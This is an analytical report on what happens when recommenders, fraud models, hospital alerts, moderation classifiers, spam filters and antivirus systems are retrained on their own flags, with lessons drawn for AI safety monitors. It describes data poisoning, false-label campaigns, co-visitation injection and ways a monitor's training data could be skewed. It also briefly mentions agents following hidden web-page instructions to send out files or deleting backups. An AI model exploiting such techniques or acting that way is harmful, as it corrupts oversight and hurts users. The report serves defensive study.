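Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users to test whether retraining a recommender on choices it has influenced makes people behave more alike than their tastes justify. The users' tastes never changed, and they could judge fairly well how much they would enjoy an item. At each step ten new items appeared and every user chose one. Users picked the item with the highest value of how good it looked multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n was its place in the recommended list. An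 item in tenth place therefore had to look more than six times as good as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

The researchers measured the similarity between two users by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, with four in common, would score 4/16, or 0.25. The choices of people with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

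When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they were retrained at every step, it kept rising above the ideal for every method except random recommendation, and users got no extra enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items less also tended to have grown more like their nearest neighbours. Users' tastes were fixed, so the extra similarity came from the feedback loop.

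Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite assumption, that recommendations do change tastes. In their simulation a user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability σ(μ). A click changes the interest by δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ. On average, each showing therefore changes the interest by:

δ · (2σ(μ) − 1)

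If δ is positive, an item with μ = 1 gains 0.46δ per showing, and an item with μ = −1 loses the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes both become strong as long as the system keeps showing the item.

The researchers ran this for 5,000 steps with 100 items, showing five at a time. Every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed its choices to about five strongly reinforced items. Recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user pushed interests to extremes faster than those that had to learn from clicks, so accuracy did not prevent this. Interests also became extreme under random recommendation, but more slowly. Much of the result therefore comes from the assumption that liking reinforces itself and that users never get bored.

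In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the site MovieLens. In each round, users accepted some recommendations, mostly from the top of the list, and the system retrained on the enlarged data. The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three recommendation methods tested. The share of the catalogue recommended to any user shrank, most clearly for a method that had initially recommended a wide range of films.

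They also derived how fast the data should shift. If the training set has D ratings, users add K new ones, and the recommended films are more popular than those in the data by an amount θ, the average popularity in the data rises by:

K · θ / (D + K)

If each of the 6,040 users added one film, the first round would move the average by 0.6% of θ. Twenty such rounds would move it by about 11% of θ if θ stayed the same. The million old ratings slow the drift but don't reverse it. A monitor retrained only on its latest flags would have no older data to slow its drift.

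Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, their recorded tastes moved further from the starting point than men's did, and towards the average of all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Something similar could happen to people who ask unusual but harmless questions, such as toxicologists or writers of safety leaflets, if a monitor is trained mostly on other people's conversations. The simulation does not show how likely that is.

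### Evidence from working platforms

Field studies of recommenders, several of which Jiang and colleagues summarise, have had more mixed results than the simulations. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that the range of films MovieLens recommended and the range its users engaged with both narrowed over time. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured the effects of users' choices and of the algorithm separately on Facebook, and found that users' choices did more to create echo chambers. Flaxman, Goel and Rao linked online services in 2016 both to greater political polarisation and to more exposure to opposing views. Several studies of online news found evidence against the idea that people get trapped in a narrow selection.

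Rating data shows traces of the loop. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) tried to separate the ratings people would have given anyway from the recommender's influence. According to a summary in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the recommender's bias was increasingly strong in datasets built up over time with a recommender running from the beginning.

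The simulations probably overstate the effect on people, who also hear about films from friends and look things up for themselves. The Facebook result in particular is a reason not to assume that the algorithm causes any narrowing seen in its data. For example, a company that sees its flags concentrate on role-play should check whether users have started to write more of it before concluding that the monitor caused the change.

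The larger difference is that a safety flag can be factually wrong and a click can't. A click reflects a user's taste, whereas a flag is supposed to record that a message breaks a rule or could help someone do harm. This gives monitor companies an advantage, because a second reviewer can reread the message and correct the label, while no reviewer can establish which film a user would have preferred without the recommendations. Thumbs-up ratings of chatbot answers are much closer to clicks, so the recommender studies are more relevant to retraining a served model on ratings than to retraining a monitor.

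Chaney and colleagues point out that testing a new recommender on clicks collected under an old one favours systems that resemble the old one. A test set made only of messages that an old monitor flagged has the same defect, since a new monitor gets no credit for catching attacks that the old one missed.

### Fake visits on real websites

Outsiders can also deliberately steer a recommender. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) did this on five working websites. Their study is unusually direct evidence that ordinary use of a service can change what it shows other people.

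They targeted lists like "People who viewed this also viewed". Such lists rely on co-visits, which occur when the same person visits two items in one session. According to a Google paper they cite, YouTube scored the similarity of two videos by dividing their number of co-visits by the product of their total views.

In a hypothetical example, a video with 5,000 views shares 3,000 co-visits with a hit that has 100,000 views. Their similarity score is 3,000 / (5,000 × 100,000), or 0.000006. An attacker tries to promote an obscure video with 1,000 views by opening it together with the first video 50 times. Counting the fake visits as views, this pair scores 50 / (5,050 × 1,050), or about 0.000009. The obscure video now ranks above the hit as a match for the first video, because the formula corrects for popularity by dividing by both videos' view counts.

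Yang, Gong and Cai attacked YouTube's recommendations using a single computer and a service that disguised the computer's address for about $10 a month. Within three weeks they had placed each of 20 randomly chosen videos in the recommendation lists of, on average, more than 200 other videos. For each promoted video, those other videos had over 600,000 views in total. They could also push a video off a list by promoting its competitors. They kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

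Every 12 hours the attack software checked which lists had changed and stopped targeting videos where it kept failing. Changes took one or two days to appear, so the attackers could try and adjust many times in three weeks. Similar attacks worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, though on a smaller scale. On Yelp, the attack put a restaurant in the lists of more than 20 others on average.

For most of these sites, the attackers knew only the public recommendation lists, which is far less than attackers needed to know in the image experiments. Someone attacking a monitor can likewise learn from seeing which messages it blocks. But the attacker can't see which of those messages a company later uses for training, and retraining a monitor may take much longer than updating a recommendation list.

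Flags are also usually checked, for example by a reviewer who reads the message before it enters the training set, whereas websites count visits without checking whether they are genuine. The closest parallel to visit counting is therefore a system that counts user reports or ratings automatically. eBay seemed to give more weight to visits from registered users, so the attackers registered ten accounts. They did not attack lists based on purchases, because buying the products would have cost too much.

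### Card fraud, where investigators check only the alerts

Card companies face a problem much closer to that of a monitor. A classifier scores payments and raises an alert for the riskiest ones, and investigators have time to check only a few. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015) that labels for the vast majority of payments arrive later. A cardholder may notice and report a fraudulent payment that raised no alert.

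The company therefore has two kinds of label. Investigators supply a few recent ones, all for payments that already looked suspicious, while labels for the rest of the traffic come late, from customers. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2017 follow-up by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, argued that most learning methods for fraud rest on assumptions that hardly hold in a real system, partly because the methods ignore this delay. The researchers designed a learning strategy for these conditions and ran their experiments on more than 75 million card payments made over three years.

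Simply pooling the two kinds of label is a bad idea because investigated alerts would be a tiny share of the data. Seventy-five million payments in three years is about 68,000 a day. If investigators check 100 alerts a day, a week produces 700 investigated alerts and about 480,000 other payments. The alerts would make up about 0.15% of the pooled examples, so a new trick that investigators had just discovered would hardly affect the model. Training on the alerts alone would overrepresent fraud. If 30 of every 100 alerts are fraud, 30% of the training data would be fraud, far above the true rate among all payments.

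*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that trains a separate classifier on each kind of label and combines their estimates. If F(x) is the estimated chance of fraud from the classifier trained on investigated alerts, and D(x) is the estimate from the one trained on late labels, the combined estimate is:

w · F(x) + (1 − w) · D(x)

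The company chooses the weight w between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, the 700 recent alerts influence the result as much as the 480,000 older labels. Suppose a payment matches a fraud method that investigators first saw yesterday, so F(x) is 0.9 while D(x) is 0.1. The combined estimate is then 0.5, high enough to put the payment near the top of the next day's list.

A company that runs a monitor could copy this arrangement, but it would usually lack the second kind of label. Cardholders have good reason to report fraud because they lose money, whereas a person who has tricked a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has no reason to report it, so the company doesn't learn of the missed attack. Late reports are more plausible where the attack has a victim, such as a user whose AI agent followed instructions hidden in a web page and sent private files to a stranger. Companies that run agents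 may therefore be able to learn from missed attacks in a way that chatbot companies cannot.

Even in card fraud, the late labels are incomplete. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements, so fraud they overlook stays in the data as genuine payments. The paper also calls it unrealistic to assume that investigators label every alert correctly. Cardholders can at least usually tell whether a payment was theirs, but deciding whether a question about dangerous chemicals breaks a company's rules often takes judgement, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

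### Hospital alerts that prevent what they predict

A hospital model's correct warnings can distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose the model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors treat the patient more intensively, and the patient survives. The hospital's records now show dangerous signs followed by survival. A model retrained on those records learns to underestimate how dangerous the signs are.

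Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such a feedback loop with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a chosen share of the correct alerts, then retrained the model. With the alert threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the model's specificity (the share of survivors for whom it raised no alert) fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

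These are relative losses. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes one case in the most detail. In that case, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, although only 5% of correct alerts had prevented a death. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die without the model, this would mean four or five prevented deaths, and false alarms among the other 900 would rise from 504 to 657. A retrained model that underestimates the risk of dangerous signs is worse at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive, so the hospital must accept more false alarms to keep catching 90% of deaths.

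Raising the share of successful alerts tenfold did less than ten times the damage. The middle column below gives the mortality model's average specificity over all rounds of retraining. The last column comes from a different simulation, in which a hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury and later built its first mortality model.

| Correct alerts that changed the outcome | Retrained mortality model | New mortality model, after use of the kidney model |
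|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The sharp initial fall can't be attributed to successful treatment alone, because another of the researchers' assumptions may explain part of it. They assumed that doctors would neglect some patients the model had cleared, and that 1% of those it had cleared correctly would die as a result. In the invented group, this would add about four deaths among patients who had looked healthy, changing nearly as many records as the prevented deaths did. Such deaths are hard to predict, so they make it harder to catch 90% of all deaths.

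Most of the decline came in the first one or two rounds, and performance then roughly levelled off. This resembles the mathematical models in which retraining settles on a stable but worse result. Vaid and colleagues also tried giving the new model data on which patients doctors had treated because of an alert and, separately, leaving those patients out, but neither repair fully restored specificity.

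The last column of the table matters for companies that use one set of conversations to train several models. The kidney model damaged the data for a mortality model trained later. When 5% of correct kidney alerts prevented the injury, only 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data changed to survivals, yet the mortality model's specificity fell by 8%. A monitor that cuts conversations short could similarly leave misleading records for the team that trains the next served model.

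Successful treatment also makes a model look worse than it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* kept a published hospital model unchanged and simulated increasingly effective treatment in response to its alerts. The model's measured accuracy dropped significantly, although its actual ability to predict had not changed. According to the paper, a hospital that mistook this drop for a real decline might update or even abandon a model that worked. Updating the model on the same records could reduce its actual ability to predict.

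How far this feedback loop affects a monitor depends on what the company labels. Suppose a monitor stops an AI agent just before it deletes a customer's backups. If the company takes its labels from incident reports, it will find no incident and may record the flag as a false positive. The next monitor then learns that such actions are harmless. If reviewers instead label the action the agent was about to take, they can still see the evidence, and the problem largely disappears. Reviewers can label most flagged chatbot messages in the same way, because they can still read a request for a bomb recipe after the monitor has blocked the answer. The risk is greater when a company judges a jailbreak by whether the model gave a harmful answer, because a blocked attack never produces one.

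### False alarms that come true

Adam and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which a wrong prediction causes the outcome that seems to confirm it. In their example, a model wrongly marks an intensive-care patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care and the patient dies earlier than necessary, so the prediction looks correct in the record. They also give an example from Zillow, an American property website. According to a 2020 analysis by Malik, the company's published price estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

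The damage can be large when the real outcome is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients would die in any case, and the model raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 9,900. If every false alarm led to a death, the records would show 199 deaths, 99 of them caused by the model. Those 99 wrong records would make up less than 1% of all records but about half of the recorded deaths.

Adam and colleagues simulated yearly retraining on a hospital dataset of about 31,000 cases under this worst-case assumption and compared two alert thresholds. The usual choice, the threshold with the best initial balance of caught deaths and false alarms, produced false alarms for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold limited them to 9%. Its balance was slightly worse at first, but it led to a better model, on average, from the fourth year of retraining onwards. A company that tests only the next version when choosing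 its monitor's threshold may therefore pick one that is worse for later versions.

Reviewers who trust a monitor's score create the same kind of label, and the simulation's worst case corresponds to reviewers who confirm every flag. The damage was smaller when reviewers deferred to the score less often. Correcting a random half of the false alarms did more to preserve the model than raising the threshold to halve their number, because a higher threshold removes only borderline errors and leaves those where the model is confidently wrong. This suggests that independent review of a monitor's flags helps more than reducing the number of flags.

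Such labels would be hard to clean up afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried three automatic methods for finding the corrupted examples. On a credit-risk dataset, none did better than random guessing, and on an income dataset, all three were worse at detecting these errors than at detecting randomly wrong labels. The corrupted labels follow the model's own predictions, so they look consistent with everything else it has learned. Performance measured on the recorded labels can appear to improve while the model gets worse.

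Keeping old data helped here, as it did in the mathematical work on stable retraining. When the researchers added each new batch to all the earlier data, frequent small updates did no more harm than occasional large ones. Frequent updates were clearly worse when the researchers trained on a moving window that dropped older cases, because corrupted labels soon made up a larger share of the data.

### What one hospital measured

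The simulations depend on how often an alert changes a patient's outcome, which hospitals seldom know. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, tried to find out for CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to warn when patients on its medical wards are getting worse. They surveyed clinicians and checked patient records for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act when they agreed.

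About one alert in ten appears to have prevented the patient's decline, based on the simulation that Colacci and colleagues considered closest to their observations. They estimate that, at that rate, each retraining would reduce the model's AUC by less than 2%. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who declines higher than one who does not. The losses would add up over repeated rounds, though leaving out of retraining the patients who had an alert but did not decline might reduce them.

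This result is much milder than the one in the intensive-care simulation, where the same measure fell by 9.5%, from 0.82 to 0.74, after a single retraining with only half as many successful alerts. The patients, models and assumptions all differed, so the gap has no single obvious explanation. The Toronto estimate deserves more weight as a guide to actual practice because it uses measured behaviour, although the retraining was simulated and 100 alerts is a small sample. A monitor company could cheaply take a similar measurement by recording, for 100 flags, what reviewers thought, what action followed and whether the flag changed the result.

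Retraining can improve hospital models. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency-department records from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on the following six years. Retraining it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. The test replayed past records, so the model's predictions could not have contaminated the retraining data by influencing whom the doctors admitted.

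Silent trials have the same limit. Hospitals often run one before relying on a new model, having it make predictions that no clinician sees. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial cannot reveal errors that reinforce themselves, because hidden predictions don't change anyone's decisions. Anthropic's silent test of its newest classifiers on real traffic could show how many messages they would flag, but not how reviewers would label those messages once they could see the scores.

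## Reports from content moderation, spam filters and antivirus software

Moderation teams, email providers and antivirus companies all use past flags to update their filters, and some have described what went wrong. Their accounts involve real attackers and users, which the simulations lacked. But each company chooses what to disclose, and often learns of an error only because someone complained.

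### How OpenAI's moderation model learned from traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually detailed account of such a loop at OpenAI, which trained a classifier to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI had to overcome the rarity of the worst content, which is still a problem even though the classifier is long out of date. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At the second rate, annotators would have to label nearly 600,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 hateful threats.

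OpenAI therefore used the current classifier to select much of what the annotators read. Engineers scored a large random sample of traffic with the latest version and picked some examples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The engineers then used the annotators' labels to train the next version.

Markov and colleagues compared this approach with purely random selection over three rounds. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 pieces of traffic, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them.

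| Content | Share of random selection | Share of active-learning selection |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Nothing undesired | 96.57% | 59.54% |

In a batch of 2,000, random selection would find fewer than one hateful threat on average, while active learning would find about 13. Active learning also improved the classifier more in every category, and Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare ones. A company that refused on principle to train on inputs its monitor selected would forgo these large improvements.

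The enrichment, between 10 and 22 times depending on the category, is far below the thousandfold increase in odds in the earlier example of an attacker whose messages always get flagged. OpenAI labelled one in 250 of the messages it scored, which capped any increase at 250-fold, and the random and uncertain examples reduced it further. The team also weighted groups of samples by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight. That would weaken an attack sent in bulk if the groups separated the attacker's messages from everyone else's, but the paper does not specify how OpenAI grouped the samples.

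The random examples also served as a small audit sample. Almost 60% of the selection was harmless, so the next version did not have the shortage of harmless examples that caused so many false positives in Sangfor's gambling experiment.

When OpenAI's auditors re-read random examples, they nearly always agreed with the annotators because nearly everything was harmless, so these audits were a poor check on the labels. OpenAI switched to auditing, for each category, ten examples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The second group can reveal harmful text that annotators missed, but only if the classifier scored it above 50%.

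The team also split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other's examples. Where a model disagreed with a label, staff audited a portion of the disputed examples, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, annotators relabelled them all. This should work well for scattered labelling errors. It would probably miss the safety leaflet and its thousand mislabelled paraphrases, because each half would contain hundreds of them and both models would learn the same mistake.

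Some of the classifier's worst errors did not depend on mislabelled examples. Early versions confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Another version tended to treat "all immigrants" as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with those words were hateful. It also gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful examples came from tweets. Nobody had planted these examples, but Nelson and colleagues exploited the same mechanism in SpamBayes. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples, many of them pairs in which the same insult was aimed at a group of people or at an object such as a blanket. This reduced the problem, but OpenAI reported that it could not eliminate it.

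### One wrong entry in Meta's image bank

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules. Software converts each image into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and can then remove every matching image without human review. Adding an image to a bank does not retrain a classifier. The case of a Colombian cartoon wrongly added to a bank is therefore evidence of how one bad label spreads, but not of how a model generalises from one.

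The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns an image that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon altered the national police crest to show three officers beating a person on the ground. It broke no rule, but a reviewer added it to a bank meant for images linked to criminal organisations. According to Meta, two reviewers must agree before an image enters that bank, so either the safeguard failed or two people made the same mistake.

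The software removed the user's post in January 2022, 16 months after it went up, when it had been viewed three times. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, this time under its rules on incitement to violence. The cartoon did not break those rules either.

Meta had also removed other people's posts of the same cartoon. Of these people, 215 appealed and 210 won, a success rate of 98%, yet the image stayed in the bank. The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the company still had not reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board took the case. Meta then removed the image from the bank, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties attached to them.

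Meta had 210 decisions showing that the entry was wrong, but no working process for using them to correct the bank. A company with a monitor could easily make the same mistake. Its support staff might unblock every user who complains while the mislabelled conversation stays in the training set. Repairing the damage would also take more work than at Meta, where deleting one entry stopped all the matches. With a classifier, engineers have to work out which examples caused the false positives and then retrain.

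Meta told the Board how many posts the bank removed but barred it from publishing the figure, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 215 people who appealed were most of those affected or a tiny fraction.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a response last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted part of what the Board asked for. It agreed to expand its rechecks of entries with many successful appeals to cover more of its banks. It declined to publish error rates for wrongly banked content, arguing that figures for single banks could confuse people without more context.

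### Automated review at Meta in 2026

The appeals that exposed the cartoon error depended on reviewers who disagreed with the software. Meta now has fewer such reviewers. In March 2026, it announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, particularly against scams and illegal content (Meta, 2026). According to the Financial Times, as reported by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of all review requests by June, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year.

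Meta says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that teams had been cut to two thirds or half of their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be accurate, since Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while the results for one language get worse.

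AI also decides appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple in Portugal who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition calling for humans to review appeals. Meta answered that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times had asked about, which makes those accounts poor evidence about the new models.

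Who decides appeals matters a good deal in a retraining loop, because a successful appeal is one of the few labels that can contradict a monitor. If a language model decides the appeal, it may make the same mistakes as the model that made the first decision, and its agreement will look like independent confirmation. Using a model also reduces the number of human labels, which raises the limit on amplified bias in Taori and Hashimoto's formula.

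The error figures don't show whether Meta trains on its models' earlier decisions, and outsiders currently know less about the systems that moderate Facebook than about OpenAI's 2022 classifier. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that its experts will remain in charge of designing, training and evaluating the systems. According to Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, concluded in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. That month, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research meant to guide companies on using language models for this work.

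### Spam marked as legitimate

Email providers get many of their labels from users. *The War Against Spam*, an early Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons help determine each sender's reputation and become part of the data the system uses to learn new rules.

These labels have large gaps. Many users click rarely or never, and those who do click mark only the filter's mistakes. The mistakes they mark are mostly spam messages in the inbox, because few people check their spam folder for legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues worried about cases where fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam. If engineers carelessly treat unreported mail as legitimate, most copies of the new spam will enter the training data with the wrong label.

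Because most users give no feedback, a few active accounts can also have a lot of influence. Suppose a spammer writes to 100,000 people and 300 of them report the message. If the spammer also sends it to 700 accounts of his own and clicks "Not Spam" on each, 70% of the feedback will favour the spam, although his accounts make up less than 1% of the recipients. Taylor and colleagues noted that spammers were already creating accounts by the thousand and getting other people to solve the picture puzzles meant to prevent this.

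Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as legitimate. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments, these groups supplied false labels.

Bursztein does not say how many reports each group sent, whether any attempt changed the filter, or how much spam got through as a result. The count also covers only attempts that Google noticed. A group that spread its clicks over many accounts might have looked like ordinary users who disagreed about whether a newsletter was spam. The report shows that serious attackers consider the training data worth attacking, but it does not show how often they succeed.

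### Reports used against innocent people

Bursztein also describes people using feedback to get legitimate content punished, to hurt a competitor, take revenge or cover their own tracks. One post on a black market discussed how to "use Google" against a business rival. In 2017 a group on the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores to lower its standing.

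Attackers also used a subtler method that required no complaint. They added fake likes to other people's legitimate content, in some cases hoping that Google would penalise the owners for cheating. A monitor for a chatbot or an agent has the same weakness wherever it reads text that outsiders can supply. Someone could fill a rival's web page with phrases that trigger the monitor, which would then flag the page every time an agent read it.

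Reports can mislead a classifier even when nobody organises them. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) found that people commonly favour their own group when they report abuse. It also cites earlier research in which people were more likely to report statements as false if the statements opposed their politics, even when they were accurate. Although 86% of social media users know that they can report content, the British regulator Ofcom found in 2023 that only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful thing they saw. A classifier trained on such reports might learn to flag whatever offends the group that reports the most.

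Official reporting schemes have not made the effects much easier to see. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritise reports from approved organisations, known as trusted flaggers. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) found that the platforms' transparency records capture these reports too poorly for anyone to properly evaluate the flaggers' work or the platforms' response. Mass reporting can get individual posts and accounts removed, but researchers would need to know which reports a platform trains on to find out whether mass reporting has also changed a classifier.

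### How antivirus companies copied a false alarm

The antivirus industry has the best-documented cases of planted examples doing damage in live systems. When an antivirus company receives a suspicious file, it decides whether the file is malicious and, if so, creates a signature, a pattern its software uses to recognise that file and similar ones on customers' computers. By 2010 each company was receiving tens of thousands of files a day, so automated systems did much of this work. Companies also checked one another's verdicts, often through VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many antivirus products, and could use a rival's verdict as a label.

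Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines ranked products on collections of up to a million files, too many for testers to check, so testers often counted a file as malicious if several scanners flagged it. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file lost marks when several others had flagged it.

In 2009 a German computer magazine created one harmless file and asked the Russian company Kaspersky to flag it. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* describes how the company repeated the test for journalists in early 2010. It made 20 harmless files, added a false detection for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies had declared the ten files malicious.

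Kaspersky conceded that some of these companies had probably flagged the files because their own rules were over-sensitive. Its account gives no figures for the ten files that Kaspersky had not flagged, though such figures would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations. ESET (2010), a competitor that had flagged none of the files, added that several companies had flagged only one or two of them, and that at least one had called them merely "suspicious".

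An unplanned case leaves less room for doubt that antivirus vendors copied one another's detections. In March 2010 the Spanish company Panda Security published a harmless file that customers could use to check their connection to its servers. Panda deliberately made its own product flag the file. Ten days later Kaspersky flagged it too, as Bredolab, an unrelated piece of real malware. Over the following weeks many other scanners flagged it, several also as Bredolab. Analysts working independently could all have misjudged the file, but they are unlikely to have picked the same wrong name.

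ESET also pointed to a report that at least two scanners had later flagged a trivial program that shared nothing with Kaspersky's ten files except the software and settings used to build it. ESET asked whether the false detections had led a company to write a general rule against such programs. If so, the error had spread from copies of the planted files to new files that resembled them. A retrained monitor could very well spread an error in this way, though Meta's image bank could not have.

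### Doctored files, 2012 and 2013

In November 2012, Kaspersky's software began to flag three popular and legitimate programs: the game store Steam, the Mail.ru games centre and the Chinese messenger QQ. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), explained that someone had been sending the company copies of these programs with malicious code added for several months. The company's systems classified the copies as malicious and stored them. When the publishers released updates, the systems found the new files very similar to the stored copies and flagged them.

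Those stored labels were correct, because the doctored copies did contain malicious code. The trouble came from the rest of each file, which belonged to the legitimate program, and several dozen such files were enough to mislead Kaspersky's system. Boris Sharov, the head of another Russian antivirus company, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that a company that analyses every file itself "will never be fooled like this". That may be true of copied verdicts, but it seems too optimistic about doctored files, because an analyst could label one correctly and still give the system a misleading example.

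On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, put the number of affected customers in the hundreds of thousands. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours. It then found that, the day before the false detections, somebody had sent its automated system hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns, and the system had mistaken the files for disguised malware. In this case, the attacker caused Microsoft's own software to produce wrong labels.

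Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, counted about 300 crafted harmless files that spring and then about 2,000 crafted junk files. Many antivirus companies shared these files with one another and created signatures for them. Two of the files reached the August test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. An attacker who gets planted files into both the training data and the test data can make a mistaken product look better than a correct one.

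### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters published a story, carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, in which two anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company of making files to trick rivals such as Microsoft, AVG and Avast into flagging harmless files. They said it had done this for more than ten years, most intensively between 2009 and 2013, with researchers working on it for weeks or months at a time. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software.

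In its formal statement, Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public, and pointed out that it had been among the victims in 2012. Eugene Kaspersky called the story nonsense. Sharov also had doubts about the story and questioned its timing, as relations between the United States and Russia were getting worse.

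The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The company's 2010 test shows that it knew how to start a false alarm, but so did the rest of the industry by then. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted to have some fun. Companies that had suffered from the files met privately in 2013 to compare notes but did not find the culprit. The attacks themselves are well established, since Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky all described receiving doctored files, but the claim that Kaspersky sent them rests on the two former employees, who are anonymous.

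The scale of the damage is also uncertain. AVG's former technology chief recalled waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, but did not say how many led to a false alarm. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus software produces false positives for many reasons, and that companies often catch them after only a few customers have noticed. Batchelder and Jia looked for signs that someone had used Microsoft's software for such an attack in the previous three months. They found six suspicious events but no conclusive evidence.

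All of these searches were for false positives, which customers can notice, for example when a printer stops working. Batchelder remembered the March attack because so many people had phoned to complain. If the crafted files had instead trained Microsoft's system to ignore a piece of malware, nobody would have known to call.

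## Reports from chatbots and coding assistants trained on their users

Spammers and malware writers attacked detectors, but some companies also train chatbots and coding assistants on what users type or how users react to the answers. Outsiders know about this training mostly from the companies' accounts of their own mistakes, although Meta also released its data.

### Tay

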